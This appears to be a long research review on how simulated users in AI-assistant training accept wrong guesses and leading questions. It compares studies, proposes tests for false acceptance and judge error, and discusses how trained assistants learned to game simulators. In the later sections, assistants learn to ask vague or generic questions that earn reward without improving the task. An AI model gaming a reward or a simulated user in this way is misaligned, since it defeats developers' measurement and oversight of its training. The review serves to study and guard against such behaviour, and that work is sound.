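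In the United States, success averaged 50.6 per cent with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in the other three countries, it ranged from 43.5 to 46.2 per cent. On average, the simulated customers were no easier to serve than the speakers of Standard American English, but much easier than the speakers of African American Vernacular English.

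The differences were larger at particular levels of difficulty. With American participants as a whole, the assistant completed 30.8 per cent of the tasks it had never completed in five attempts with the simulated user, but only 39.0 per cent of those it had completed three times out of five. The average gap across levels was 15.1 percentage points. Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably luck, because some tasks that fail five times in a row would succeed on a sixth attempt with the same simulated user. Luck less readily explains the fall from 60 to 39 per cent, though there were only three tasks per level.

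In a shop task, a user who accepts the assistant's wrong guess would often get the right action with the wrong details, such as an exchange for the wrong colour. Seshadri and colleagues found such errors in 32.2 per cent of conversations with simulated users, compared with 25.2 per cent for human speakers of Standard American English and 39.0 per cent for human speakers of African American Vernacular English. This evidence is indirect, because wrong details have other causes too, but it doesn't suggest that simulated users accept more wrong guesses than people do.

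The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users to assign blame. The user alone was at fault in 62.2 per cent of the human conversations and 40.0 per cent of the simulated ones. They suggest that simulated users either follow their instructions more precisely or adapt more readily to what the assistant says. The first would reduce false acceptance, while the second would increase it.

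### Sales pitches, bad advice and flattery

The people in these two studies were given a goal, so they had no reason to lose interest in it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses data from real customers: 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children, of which 793 ended in a payment. At up to three points in each of 374 conversations, Chen gave a Claude model the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and had it write the parent's next message. Chen then used a second model prompt to classify the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

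Among parents who never bought, 25.1 per cent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. Parents seriously considered the purchase in 21.9 per cent of the real messages and 40.1 per cent of the simulated ones. For example, one simulated parent asked "How much?" where the real parent wrote "Busy". The share on the point of buying was 4.3 per cent in both, so the simulated parents showed more interest but weren't quicker to agree.

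The simulator had no information about which parents would eventually buy, so it could hardly have reproduced the non-buyers' reluctance in full. When Chen's instructions allowed it to be uninterested or impatient, its average error almost disappeared, but it became too reluctant when playing parents who did buy. A simulated user with a hidden intent has an advantage here because its prompt states that intent.

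Chen also compared replies according to what the sales agent had just done, which bears more closely on leading questions.

| Sales agent's last move | Resisting: real | Resisting: simulated | Considering: real | Considering: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 10.6% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Sales pitch | 11.8% | 5.6% | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Push to close the sale | 18.9% | 10.7% | 41.4% | 52.1% |

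After a pitch, simulated parents considered buying 30 percentage points more often than real ones, while after a neutral question the difference was about one point. This fits the idea that simulated users respond to the suggestion in what they hear. The resistance figures don't fit it as well, since simulated parents resisted about 8 points less than real ones after both neutral questions and pushes to close. There were only 85 neutral questions, so the results for those are uncertain.

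In *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) varied the quality of the suggestions. Paid participants shopped for clothes with one of two AI recommenders, without knowing which. One was helpful, and the other was designed to misread keywords and search badly. Three simulated users based on Google's Gemini models then had 300 conversations with each recommender.

The simulated user that had only a prompt stayed polite and patient with the bad recommender. The other two drew on real shoppers' conversations, one through examples in its prompt and one through training. They showed frustration and rejected more suggestions, even though those conversations were all with the good recommender. They also accepted recommendations at a rate closer to that of real people.

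*ConvApparel* (2026), a dataset paper covering 4,146 conversations with 897 participants, reports that real shoppers accepted a surprising number of bad recommendations. Participants were less satisfied with the bad recommender, but acceptance of recommendations fell by only 10.8 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Someone browsing for clothes may not have a firm idea of what they want, so accepting a poor suggestion isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, developers can't infer acceptance from frustration and need to measure it separately.

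A simulated user can also agree with the assistant's opinions. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models about subjects such as their values and emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each person, using a profile that included the person's own account of their values. An automatic grader scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 for excessive praise, unwarranted agreement and seeking approval. People averaged 1.18, with 90 per cent scoring the minimum, while the simulated users averaged 3.41. The simulated users also disclosed more about themselves, averaging 3.93 for self-disclosure against 2.54 for people.

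The difference in agreement appeared in the simulated users' first response to the assistant, then grew. This is clear evidence that simulated users have a more agreeable manner than real ones, at least when the simulator is GPT-4o, a model from 2024. But the score combines praise with agreement, and the conversations didn't test whether a simulated user would confirm the assistant's wrong guess about what it wanted.

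### Models that say no

Other experiments found the opposite tendency. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested five models on classification tasks drawn from legal texts. In the neutral version, the model chose between two labels. In other versions, it answered a yes/no or agree/disagree question about the first label. An acquiescent model would answer "yes" or "agree" more often than it chose the first label in the neutral version.

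In English, all five models did the reverse, rejecting the first label more often when the question was yes/no. GPT-4o rejected it in 37 per cent of the 3,394 neutral questions and 63 per cent of the yes/no versions. Across the five models, rejections rose by 31 to 203 per cent. German and Polish questions produced no consistent pattern.

In all the paper's English results, models rejected the first label more often when the question asked about that label alone. This supports a different reading from the paper's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. When the question was whether the model disagreed with the first label, "no" meant accepting it. GPT-4o accepted that label 2,129 times in the neutral version but said "no" only 1,476 times in this version. The other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral choices implied.

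The order of the options may explain part of this. The neutral version listed that label first, and models can favour whatever comes first. When GPT-4o played the participants in Kirk and colleagues' study, it ranked the first of four assistants best in 44.9 per cent of trials and the last in 7.2 per cent, although the order was random. If simulated users have the same bias, a neutral question such as "Inside or on the terrace?" could also make a user with no preference appear to have one.

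To study disagreement within conversations, Huang took real WildChat chats in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said, and had models write the user's next message. A language model then judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back, which included doubting or rejecting what the assistant had said and insisting on the user's own position.

| Simulated user | Pushback after a challenge | Real users, same conversations | Pushback after an endorsement | Real users, same conversations |
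|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 19.7% | 25.6% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 21.4% | 33.0% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 21.2% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 21.2% | 7.1% | 9.4% |

Four of the five simulators pushed back more than real users did. The two GPT models replied in about 1,800 conversations each, and the Claude models in only about 200. Real users pushed back more than twice as often when the assistant disagreed with them as when it agreed. GPT-6 Luna pushed back about as often in both cases, so it often disputed a view its simulated user was supposed to hold.

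The assistant's factual accuracy affected Luna's responses more than those of real users. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21.1 per cent of the time if a judge model considered the assistant correct, and 48.8 per cent if not. After an endorsement, the figures were 16.2 and 58.1 per cent. Real users' rates varied much less, from 19.3 to 23.8 per cent after a challenge and from 7.2 to 12.2 per cent after an endorsement. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna explained what was wrong with it.

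Luna was also much more likely than people to say that the assistant had misunderstood. After a challenge, 21.2 per cent of its messages said this, usually with words like "I meant", compared with 5.7 per cent of real replies. An AI auditor read 40 of these messages from Luna and found that 19 gave the request a new meaning, often by inventing something the user had never mentioned. A simulated user that did this during training would be changing its goal.

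These comparisons leave out users who didn't reply, and real users left slightly more often after a challenge. The judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the simulators. Of two other judges, one also found Luna less sensitive to challenges than real users, and the other found almost no difference. The evidence that some simulators dispute too much is still substantial, and it comes from much newer models than the GPT-4o results on flattery.

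### Why both sets of findings can be true

A user can be cooperative in one respect and argumentative in another. For example, someone can thank an assistant and volunteer an order number, then dispute a claim about black holes. These behaviors don't determine whether the same person would accept the assistant's suggestion of a table for two, which depends partly on what they can check the suggestion against.

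A model answering a legal question can check the text and isn't playing a role. A simulated user in a factual dispute can draw on everything it learned in training, but it can check a guess about party size only against its hidden intent. In a customer-service task, cooperating means supplying details and moving the conversation along, and a simulated user can do both while still rejecting a wrong detail.

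Huang's results are therefore hard to extend to guesses about preferences. When the assistant's challenge was correct, Luna pushed back about as often as real users did. Most of its extra pushback after challenges came when it could have recognised a factual error, and a wrong guess about party size contains no such error. But a model that tends to check claims might also check the guess against its instructions and reply "No, four".

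Even then, the simulated user might reject guesses that contradict its intent but still accept unsupported ones. For example, if the intent doesn't include a seating preference, it might agree to a seat outside because nothing in the intent contradicts that guess.

Only evidence on whether users accept guesses about what they want bears directly on leading questions. For people, the closest evidence is the experiment by Zou and colleagues, although its participants were assigned a target product. For simulated users, Wang and colleagues provide some early evidence from models that were given a hidden search intent in their prompt and answered clarifying questions.

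Researchers trained a small model to write the searcher's replies. Out of about 1,290 replies, they examined 360 that differed sharply from the human ones. In 122 of these, or about 9 per cent of all replies, the model gave the wrong type of answer, such as "yes" where the person had said "no", or "no" where the person had said "yes". For example, one searcher wanted websites that appraise antiques, but the model answered "No" when the assistant asked whether the searcher needed an antique appraised.

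GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, was cooperative in a different way. In a sample of 100 replies, it never gave a bare yes or no. One searcher wanted the sports section of a Milwaukee newspaper, and the assistant asked which medium the searcher preferred the newspaper to be in. The human replied, "I don't understand." GPT-4 replied that either a physical or a digital format would do. That fairly expresses no preference, but GPT-4 was treating a confusing question as a sensible one. Wang and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on such replies could learn that the quality of its questions doesn't matter.

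Their search results also show that a simulated user can score higher than humans by disclosing too much. They measured how well a search engine ranked documents after each reply, on a scale where 1 is a perfect top result. On one of the two collections, human replies scored 0.198, GPT-4's scored 0.211, and a program that repeated the hidden intent in reply to every question scored 0.216. Crowd workers rated the program's replies as the least natural of the three kinds they judged, but the search score did not measure naturalness.

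Neither the 9 per cent error rate nor the sample of GPT-4 replies gives a false-acceptance rate, because neither separates out the questions in which the assistant guessed wrong.

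## Testing a simulated user with true and false proposals

A developer can measure a simulated user's false-acceptance rate before training starts. Because the developer writes the hidden intent, they know which guesses are wrong. They ask the simulated user prepared questions, some containing a right guess and some a wrong one, and count how often it accepts each kind.

### Six questions, asked under two intents

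In the restaurant booking example, the hidden intent is dinner for four at eight o'clock. The developer asks the simulated user about the party size in several ways, adds a question whose answer isn't in the intent, and records the replies. Then the developer changes only the party size in the intent, from four to two, and asks the same questions again.

| Question | Wording | Faithful reply, party of four | Faithful reply, party of two |
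|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | How many people is the table for? | Four. | Two. |
| Neutral choice | Is it for two people or four? | Four. | Two. |
| Proposal of four | Is it for four people? | Yes. | No, two. |
| Proposal of two | Is it for two people? | No, four. | Yes. |
| Presupposition of two | What time should I book the table for two? | Eight, but there are four of us. | Eight. |
| Unanswerable question | Do any of your guests have allergies? | I don't know. | I don't know. |

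In the first five rows, a faithful reply changes when the party size changes. A reply that stays the same carries no information about the party size. The last row is a control because the party size doesn't affect what the user knows about allergies.

Swapping the intent turns each false proposal into a true one with the same wording, so any difference in the replies must come from the intent. A simulated user that says yes to "Is it for two people?" under both intents is acquiescing, while one that says no both times is just as useless for training, even though its false-acceptance rate is zero. Saying no too often is also a practical concern, since Huang found that several recent models disputed what the assistant said more often than real users did.

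Several details of the set-up affect the result:

- The conversation so far must fit both intents. If the user has already mentioned four guests, changing the party to two makes the user contradict itself.
- Each question needs a fresh copy of the conversation, so that one reply can't influence the next.
- In neutral choices, the developer should alternate which option comes first, because models can favour the first one.
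- Some questions should come late in a conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' study, simulated users became more agreeable as the conversation went on.
- The simulated user needs the same model, prompt and sampling settings as in training, and should answer each question several times.

The wrong guesses also have to be believable, because almost any simulated user will reject an absurd one, such as a table for ninety. The developer can collect realistic guesses from the questions the assistant asks in trial conversations, then put each question to one simulated user whose intent makes the guess right and to another whose intent makes it wrong.

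The test should also include guesses that the intent neither supports nor contradicts, such as the seat on the terrace.

### Five rates and their uncertainty

Each rate needs its own denominator:

- **False acceptance** is the share of false proposals that the simulated user accepts. Proposals that contradict the intent and proposals that merely lack support need separate figures.
- **True acceptance** is the share of true proposals that it accepts.
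- **Correction** is the share of false proposals to which it replies with the right answer, as in "No, four". A bare "no" is a rejection without a correction. False presuppositions need a separate correction rate.
- **Over-disclosure** is the share of replies that reveal a hidden detail the question didn't ask for. The developer has to decide beforehand what each question entitles the user to reveal. It makes sense to allow corrections, or "No, four" would count as a fault.
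- **Appropriate "I don't know"** is the share of unanswerable questions to which the simulated user admits that it lacks the answer. The share of answerable questions that get the same reply belongs beside it, since a user could score perfectly by never knowing anything.

The information in a simulated user's yes or no depends on how often it accepts true proposals and how often it accepts false ones. Suppose two intents are equally likely, and the user accepts 95 per cent of true proposals and 15 per cent of false ones. Its answer then carries about 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit from a perfectly reliable user. If it accepts true and false proposals at the same rate, its answer carries no information, whatever that rate is.

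If the simulated user accepts 30 of 200 false proposals, its false-acceptance rate is 15 per cent, and the 95 per cent Wilson interval for that proportion runs from about 11 to 21 per cent. In the earlier example with four intents, a leading question began to look better than a neutral one at about 16 per cent, so this sample is too small to show whether the simulator's true rate is above or below that threshold. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either way takes about 1,200 false proposals, which is practical when a model writes the replies.

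The calculation assumes that the 200 results are independent. Five proposals about each of 40 intents give the developer less information than one proposal about each of 200, because errors in replies about the same intent tend to occur together. The developer can account for this by resampling whole intents, rather than single replies, when calculating the interval.

An average can also hide a topic on which the simulated user often accepts false proposals, and an assistant could learn to exploit it. If the 200 proposals cover 20 topics equally, each topic gets ten, and a topic with no false acceptances could still have a true rate as high as 28 per cent. A developer who cares about particular topics needs a large enough sample from each.

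### Counting conversations or counting proposals

The closest thing to a published false-acceptance rate is in *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A judge model reads each finished conversation alongside the user's instructions and marks the simulated user on 12 pass-or-fail criteria in four groups: faithfulness to the facts, obedience to the user's rules, pursuit of the goal, and format. A conversation passes a group only if it passes every criterion in it. The overall score, called the Composite Behavioral Score, is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates, so one low rate reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Three pass rates of 0.95 and one of 0.35 give a score of 0.665, compared with 0.80 for a simulator that gets 0.80 in all four groups.

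One of the faithfulness criteria is "ungrounded confirmation". A simulated user fails it by agreeing when the assistant proposes a detail that is wrong or missing from the user's instructions. In the judge's example, the assistant asks the user to confirm an email address that appears nowhere in the instructions, and the user says yes. The user passes if it corrects the assistant or expresses doubt.

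The standard simulated user failed this criterion in 8.0 per cent of conversations on shop tasks from τ³-Bench, a corrected successor to τ-bench. Four alternatives, including two that checked each reply before sending it, failed in 6.5 to 7.8 per cent. Zheng and colleagues' simulator, which keeps the user's goals in a separate agenda, failed in 4.9 per cent.

These rates are shares of all conversations, and a simulated user can accept a false proposal only if the assistant makes one. The rates can therefore look low even if the simulated user often accepts false proposals. Zheng and colleagues give no count of false proposals. Suppose, for illustration, that 8 per cent of conversations contain a false acceptance and 20 per cent contain a false proposal. The simulated user then accepts a false proposal in 40 per cent of the conversations that contain one.

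An assistant that learns to ask leading questions can exploit the simulated user's 40 per cent acceptance rate for false proposals. If it starts making a false proposal in every conversation, the share of conversations with a false acceptance rises from 8 to 40 per cent, even though the simulated user behaves as before. A test with a cautious assistant would not have revealed this risk.

Even the 40 per cent figure is a rate per conversation, not per proposal. If each of those conversations contained two false proposals, and the simulated user treated them independently, accepting only about 23 per cent of the proposals would make it give way at least once in 40 per cent of conversations. Prepared questions avoid this ambiguity because the developer knows how many false proposals there were.

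The criterion also misses some false acceptances. If the user's budget is $100 and the user agrees to pay $110, the judge records a "constraint violation" instead. The standard simulator violated constraints in 44.8 per cent of its shop conversations, and Zheng and colleagues' own simulator did so in 21.7 per cent. But constraint violations also include revealing information too early, so the figures don't measure how often the simulated user accepted something it should have refused.

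Zheng and colleagues also counted "illusory" successes, in which the assistant completed the task but the simulated user broke at least one of the 12 criteria. These made up 48.1 to 60.6 per cent of successes with the standard simulator and the other alternatives, and 33.6 per cent with their own simulator. In many of them, the simulated user revealed key information early or gave way when the assistant struggled.

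However, a success counts as illusory even if the simulated user's only error was to omit the marker that ends the conversation, which gives the assistant no help with the task. In one published example, the user was supposed to ask for an expensive hotel and then choose the cheapest one. The assistant found two hotels, both expensive, and the user simply took the cheaper one. A real customer might well do the same. The percentages show how many successes came from flawed simulations, but the assistant might have achieved many of them with a faithful user too.

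### Two sets of prepared questions

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated user with prepared questions much like those above. The simulated user plays a plaintiff seeking advice about a Chinese civil case and has the key facts from the court's judgment. Two legal experts wrote three questions for each of 72 cases. In a fourth condition, the researchers repeated the direct question after removing the relevant fact from the simulated user's information.

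| Condition | What the question does | Adequate reply | Over-disclosure | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Asks outright for a missing fact | 94.4% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Indirect | Asks for the same fact in everyday words or through a piece of evidence | 91.7% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Broad | Mentions a legal concept without asking for a fact | Not scored | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Withheld | Repeats the direct question after the fact has gone | 93.1% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

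In the withheld condition, an adequate reply admits ignorance. The comparison between the direct and withheld conditions works like the intent swap. The wording stays the same but the user's knowledge changes, so the reply should change too. The simulated user answered adequately in 68 of 72 cases when it had the fact and admitted ignorance in 67 of 72 when it didn't.

Before seeing any replies, the experts agreed on the minimum answer to each question and on what else the user could reasonably reveal. They then judged the replies separately and agreed on 93.1 per cent of verdicts about adequacy, 97.2 per cent about factual errors and 89.6 per cent about over-disclosure. Over-disclosure is evidently hard to judge consistently, even with rules set in advance.

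None of the four conditions offers the simulated user a wrong answer, so they don't test whether it follows its prompt's instruction not to treat the AI's assumptions as confirmed facts. The results support its answers to straightforward questions but don't measure how often it accepts false proposals. A fifth condition could measure this by having the assistant suggest something false. In a dispute over unpaid wages, for example, the assistant could ask, "It was the foreman who hired you, wasn't it?" when, according to the facts, someone else did.

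Naous and colleagues came closer to testing false proposals. Each of their 2,000 test conversations opens with a factual question, such as who sang the song "I'm a Nut". GPT-4o, playing the assistant, replies that it isn't sure and suggests something else, such as exploring unusual musical instruments. The simulated user writes the next message, and GPT-4o judges whether the user refuses the suggestion and sticks to the original request.

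When GPT-4o simulated the user, it kept to the request 71.0 per cent of the time, compared with 88.7 per cent for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 94.7 per cent for UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages. GPT-4o therefore departed from the request more than twice as often as GPT-4o-mini, so a developer can't assume that a stronger assistant will keep to the request more reliably when it simulates a user.

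The assistant's suggestion in this test changes the subject, whereas a leading question guesses at what the user already wants. Someone who hears that the assistant doesn't know the singer might sensibly move on, so without a human score for comparison it isn't clear that 100 per cent is the best result. The test also has no true proposals, so a simulated user could get a perfect score by ignoring the assistant and repeating its own question. This is a real possibility, because in a separate experiment Naous and colleagues had to filter out messages in which UserLM-8b repeated itself word for word. Adding conversations in which the assistant offers exactly what the user asked for would expose this behaviour.

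A companion test checks how simulated users handle questions they shouldn't be able to answer. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A faithful simulated user should say they don't know. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer anyway in 61 per cent of 2,000 conversations, and UserLM-8b did so in 6 per cent. It is harder for a model to play a user who doesn't know the answer when the model itself does, so the unanswerable questions should cover some general knowledge the user lacks as well as private details such as order numbers.

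### When a language model does the marking

A developer who collects thousands of replies will probably have a language model sort them, and the model's mistakes will affect the measured rate. *ARGUS* checked its judge against 90 conversations that five of its researchers marked themselves. It measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two judges always agree. On ungrounded confirmation, the main judge, a Qwen model, scored 0.935 against the human marks, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.539 with the same instructions.

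The high score is less reassuring than it looks, because high agreement on a rare fault mostly reflects agreement about conversations in which nothing went wrong. If the human markers found fault with 8 per cent of conversations, a judge that never found fault would agree with them on the other 92 per cent and score 0.91.

The low score is worrying whatever the cause. For a pass-or-fail judgment, an AC1 of 0.539 means the two sides disagree at least 23 per cent of the time, far more than the 3.1-percentage-point gap between the standard simulator and the one in *ARGUS*. The definition may contribute to the disagreement. If a shop assistant reads out a correct address that is in its database but not in the user's instructions, careful judges could differ on whether the user was wrong to confirm it.

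Rankings of simulators seem to depend less on the judge. When Zheng and colleagues had a third model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mark the shop conversations, it agreed with the Qwen judge in 92 per cent of comparisons between two simulators built on the same model. However, those comparisons used the overall score rather than the false-acceptance rate. A reliable ranking also isn't enough for a training reward, which depends on the actual value of that rate.

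Even a fairly good judge can distort a low acceptance rate. Suppose the simulated user accepts 5 per cent of false proposals, and the judge detects 90 per cent of these acceptances but also marks 5 per cent of the proper replies as acceptances. The measured rate is then 4.5 + 4.75 = 9.25 per cent, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the replies marked as acceptances are actually proper replies.

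If the developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it is easy to correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Here that gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05. Estimating the catch rate requires a set of human-labelled replies with many real acceptances. A random sample of 90 conversations with an 8 per cent failure rate would contain only about seven acceptances.

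Judging a reply to a prepared question is also easier than searching a whole conversation for a mistake. The judge gets one reply and the right answer, and decides whether the user accepted the guess, rejected it, corrected it or expressed doubt. A simple program could do this for many replies.

The judge needs to see the reply. Zhang and colleagues also had a judge assess their direct and indirect questions without seeing the replies. The judge approved 136 of the 144 questions, but 10 of those 136 drew replies that were inadequate, revealed too much or contained an error.

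### Simulators with deliberate faults

Another way to check a test is to give it a simulated user with a known fault. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tested several published sets of metrics this way. Its simulated users replayed real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on projects such as web apps and designs. Each session ran once with a normal simulated user and once with a faulty one. The ten faults included pursuing a different goal, forgetting requirements, revealing every requirement at the start, and approving broken work.

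A set of metrics counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its scores fell reliably. By that generous standard, three earlier sets detected six, five and six of the ten faults. The paper's own set detected all ten, but its designers built it in response to the gaps they found, so the comparison favours it.

Approving broken work is the fault most like false acceptance, because the user agrees to an untrue claim that the job is done. The earlier sets gave higher overall scores to simulated users with this fault than to normal ones. For individual metrics, the paper reports the probability that a normal group of sessions scores higher than a faulty group, where 50 per cent is chance. The best metric in VISTA, one of the earlier sets, reached 1 per cent, so it almost always gave higher scores to the users who approved broken work.

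The paper's new measures of group behaviour reached 100 per cent when every session in the group had the fault, but did no better than chance when half or fewer had it. SimulatorArena, another of the earlier sets, did slightly better on these mixed groups, reaching 66 per cent when half the sessions were faulty. A simulated user that accepts false claims only some of the time could therefore pass most of these tests.

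Cutting sessions short raised some of the scores, because the normal simulated user talked more than real people did and stopping it early made its session lengths more realistic. A fault can therefore make a simulated user look more like people on average, which is a good reason to test false acceptance directly.

Some failures appeared without anyone deliberately introducing a fault. One simulated user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both image files, while another delivered only written prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". A developer can learn nothing from praise that stays the same when the work changes, or from a yes that stays the same when the user's intent is swapped.

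A developer can test the prepared questions in the same way. Suppose the simulated user normally accepts 10 per cent of false proposals. A short program can pick 20 per cent of the false proposals at random and replace the user's replies to them with "Yes, that's right". The actual acceptance rate is now 28 per cent, because the program has also turned a fifth of the 90 per cent that the user would have rejected into acceptances. If the test reports a much lower rate, the judge is missing acceptances. The developer can then confine the forced agreement to a single topic and see whether the test still detects it.

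## What assistants learn from cooperative simulated users

An assistant can learn three habits from an overly cooperative simulated user. It can learn to ask vague questions, because they prompt the user to reveal more of its intent. It can adapt to the quirks of one simulated user and do worse with others. It can also learn to ask leading questions, which suggest an answer for the user to agree with. Researchers have seen vague questions emerge in training, and the evidence on adaptation to one simulator is mixed. None of the experiments described here were designed to test whether training encourages leading questions.

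### Asking for "anything else"

In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues trained their question-asking model on shop tasks from τ-bench, with the reward based on the true goal. The simulated user had a version of the standard τ-bench prompt, including its rule to reveal information gradually. When the model asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the user treated this as a cue to reveal the next part of the goal. The model quickly learned to ask such vague questions repeatedly.

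The rule about gradual disclosure probably made this worse. It stops the simulated user from revealing everything at once, so there is more to reveal on later turns, and any invitation to continue will elicit some of it.

The reward measured the information correctly, since each reply was true and brought the model closer to the goal. But the model had contributed nothing by asking, and a real person who thinks the request is complete will answer "no". Deng and colleagues report that the habit failed in more complex tasks, where the assistant needed precise details, and produced unnatural dialogue loops. They give no figures for these early runs.

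They then wrote a stricter prompt for the simulated user, with these additions:

- If the question is vague or generic, reply "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked."
- In response to such questions, give information only if it bears directly on the current step of the task.
- If the question is too vague to answer, ask the assistant to be more specific.
- If the assistant sends placeholder text instead of a question, reply "Who are you talking to?"

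The last rule suggests how obliging the original simulated user was. The assistant's prompt contained a line of placeholder text where its question should go. A model that copied this line instead of asking a question would presumably still have received a useful reply.

The strict prompt also has weaknesses. Because it makes an exception for information that bears on the current step, a generic question can still succeed. The reply "No, that's all" is untrue when the user has more to say, so an assistant could learn never to ask a closing question that real customers often find helpful. The prompt still has no rule for wrong guesses.

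Training with the strict user produced a more selective assistant, which asked 1.3 questions per task, compared with 4.2 for the same model before training. But Deng and colleagues went back to the standard prompt for testing, so the assistant faced a more talkative user than the one it had trained with. The tests show that it no longer depended on asking many vague questions, but not how it would manage with a user who volunteers little.

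Task success alone also makes it hard to tell good questions from bad ones here. The agent that carried out the tasks succeeded in 15.4 per cent of them with no clarifying questions and 17.8 per cent with the trained model's questions. Even when the user gave the whole goal in its first message, the agent succeeded in only 18 per cent. Good questions could therefore add less than three percentage points.

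### Targeted and generic questions

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, checked for the same habit under a different reward, one that credits a question when the reply changes what the assistant does next. After each reply, the method computes the log-probability of the assistant's next action twice, once with the reply and once with "No information found." in its place. The information reward is the difference between the two, averaged over the action's tokens.

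This reward doesn't depend on whether the reply is true. Suppose the assistant asks "A table for two, right?", the simulated user says "yes", and the assistant books for two. If the probability of that booking was 0.9 after the yes and would have been 0.3 without an answer, the reward for the question is the natural logarithm of 0.9 / 0.3, or about 1.1 (treating the booking as a single piece of text). The reward is the same whether the party has two people or four.

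Kong and colleagues combine the information reward with a score for the task's outcome. They sample five attempts at each task and use a "gate" to set the weight of the information reward. The weight is greatest when all five attempts have the same outcome and shrinks as the outcomes diverge, so that the information reward can guide training when the outcome scores can't.

A false yes is hardest to catch when all attempts in a group have the same outcome. Early in training on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, this was true of 76 to 81 per cent of groups of five attempts, depending on the model. In those groups, the information reward alone determined which turns the algorithm reinforced.

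Kong and colleagues looked for reward hacking by comparing targeted questions, which ask for a detail the task needs (such as an order number), with generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?" They made this comparison for the full method and for a version that replaces the gate with a fixed weight.

| Measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the best-rewarded tenth of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
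| Generic questions among the best-rewarded tenth of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average information reward for a generic question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned a higher information reward than targeted ones. Both versions used the same formula for this reward, so the difference came from the trained assistants. The assistant trained without the gate relied more on the replies to its generic questions when choosing what to do next. Its reward also correlated more strongly with reply length, at 0.35 compared with 0.16 for the full method.

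The shares in the first two rows partly reflect how often each assistant asked each kind of question, but the averages don't. The averages support Deng and colleagues' finding with a different reward and different tasks, and this time with numbers.

Training on the information reward alone did little to improve the assistants' test scores. One model's average across 13 scores fell from 0.326 before training to 0.319 after it, and the other's rose from 0.267 to 0.312. Adding the outcome score and the gate raised the averages to 0.481 and 0.455. An assistant can evidently learn to make the user's replies affect its actions without getting much better at the task.

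The diagnostic can't detect leading questions. It counts a question as targeted if it asks for at least one detail the task needs, so "Is it a table for two?" qualifies. An assistant that moved from generic questions to leading ones would appear to have improved.

### Broad questions that also worked with people

A simulated user that refuses generic questions can still reward fairly broad ones. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, the assistant had to write a detailed description of a photo it couldn't see. The researchers took a full description, hid 1 to 15 details, and gave the assistant a request based on the rest. During training, the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description.

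The simulated user was prompted to reply "Ask me about one specific thing" to open-ended questions. If a question covered several things, the user was to answer only the most relevant one.

The researchers trained one version of the assistant with a patient user who answered every question, and another with an impatient user who could stop early. With a patient user at test time, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7 per cent of the hidden details, and the trained versions recovered 78.2 and 76.4 per cent. When the assistants couldn't ask questions, the figures were 14.8, 13.6 and 18.2 per cent. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the conversations, not from better guesses about what photos tend to contain.

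It could still have come from a user who said too much. The researchers had a judge model examine 667 answers from the patient user to each trained assistant.

| What the judge found | Trained with the patient user | Trained with the impatient user |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden details in an answer | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Share of answers that revealed at least two | 31% | 20% |
| Details the assistant had asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
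| Details within a topic the assistant had asked about | 81% | 83% |
| Details the user volunteered | 1% | 3% |
| Refusals to answer an open-ended question | 5% | 15% |
| "No preference" answers | 15% | 17% |

The researchers conclude that the assistants didn't simply exploit the simulator, because the user volunteered so little. That is reasonable but incomplete, because the user often gave more than the one detail per answer that the prompt allowed. For the assistant trained with the patient user, refusals and "no preference" made up a fifth of the answers. If those contained no hidden details, a user who kept to the rule could have given at most 0.8 details per answer instead of 1.06, so about a quarter of the details came from breaking the rule.

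The audit didn't include the untrained assistant, so it doesn't show whether training made these generous answers more common, but the wording of the questions suggests that it did. When the assistants could ask a fixed number of questions, training made each question 22 to 37 words longer on average. In the later study with people, the trained assistant's typical questions began "What specific details should be included for the buildings", while the untrained one asked questions like "What color are the lanterns?" A question about buildings names a topic, which is enough to avoid the refusal, but lets the user mention several details.

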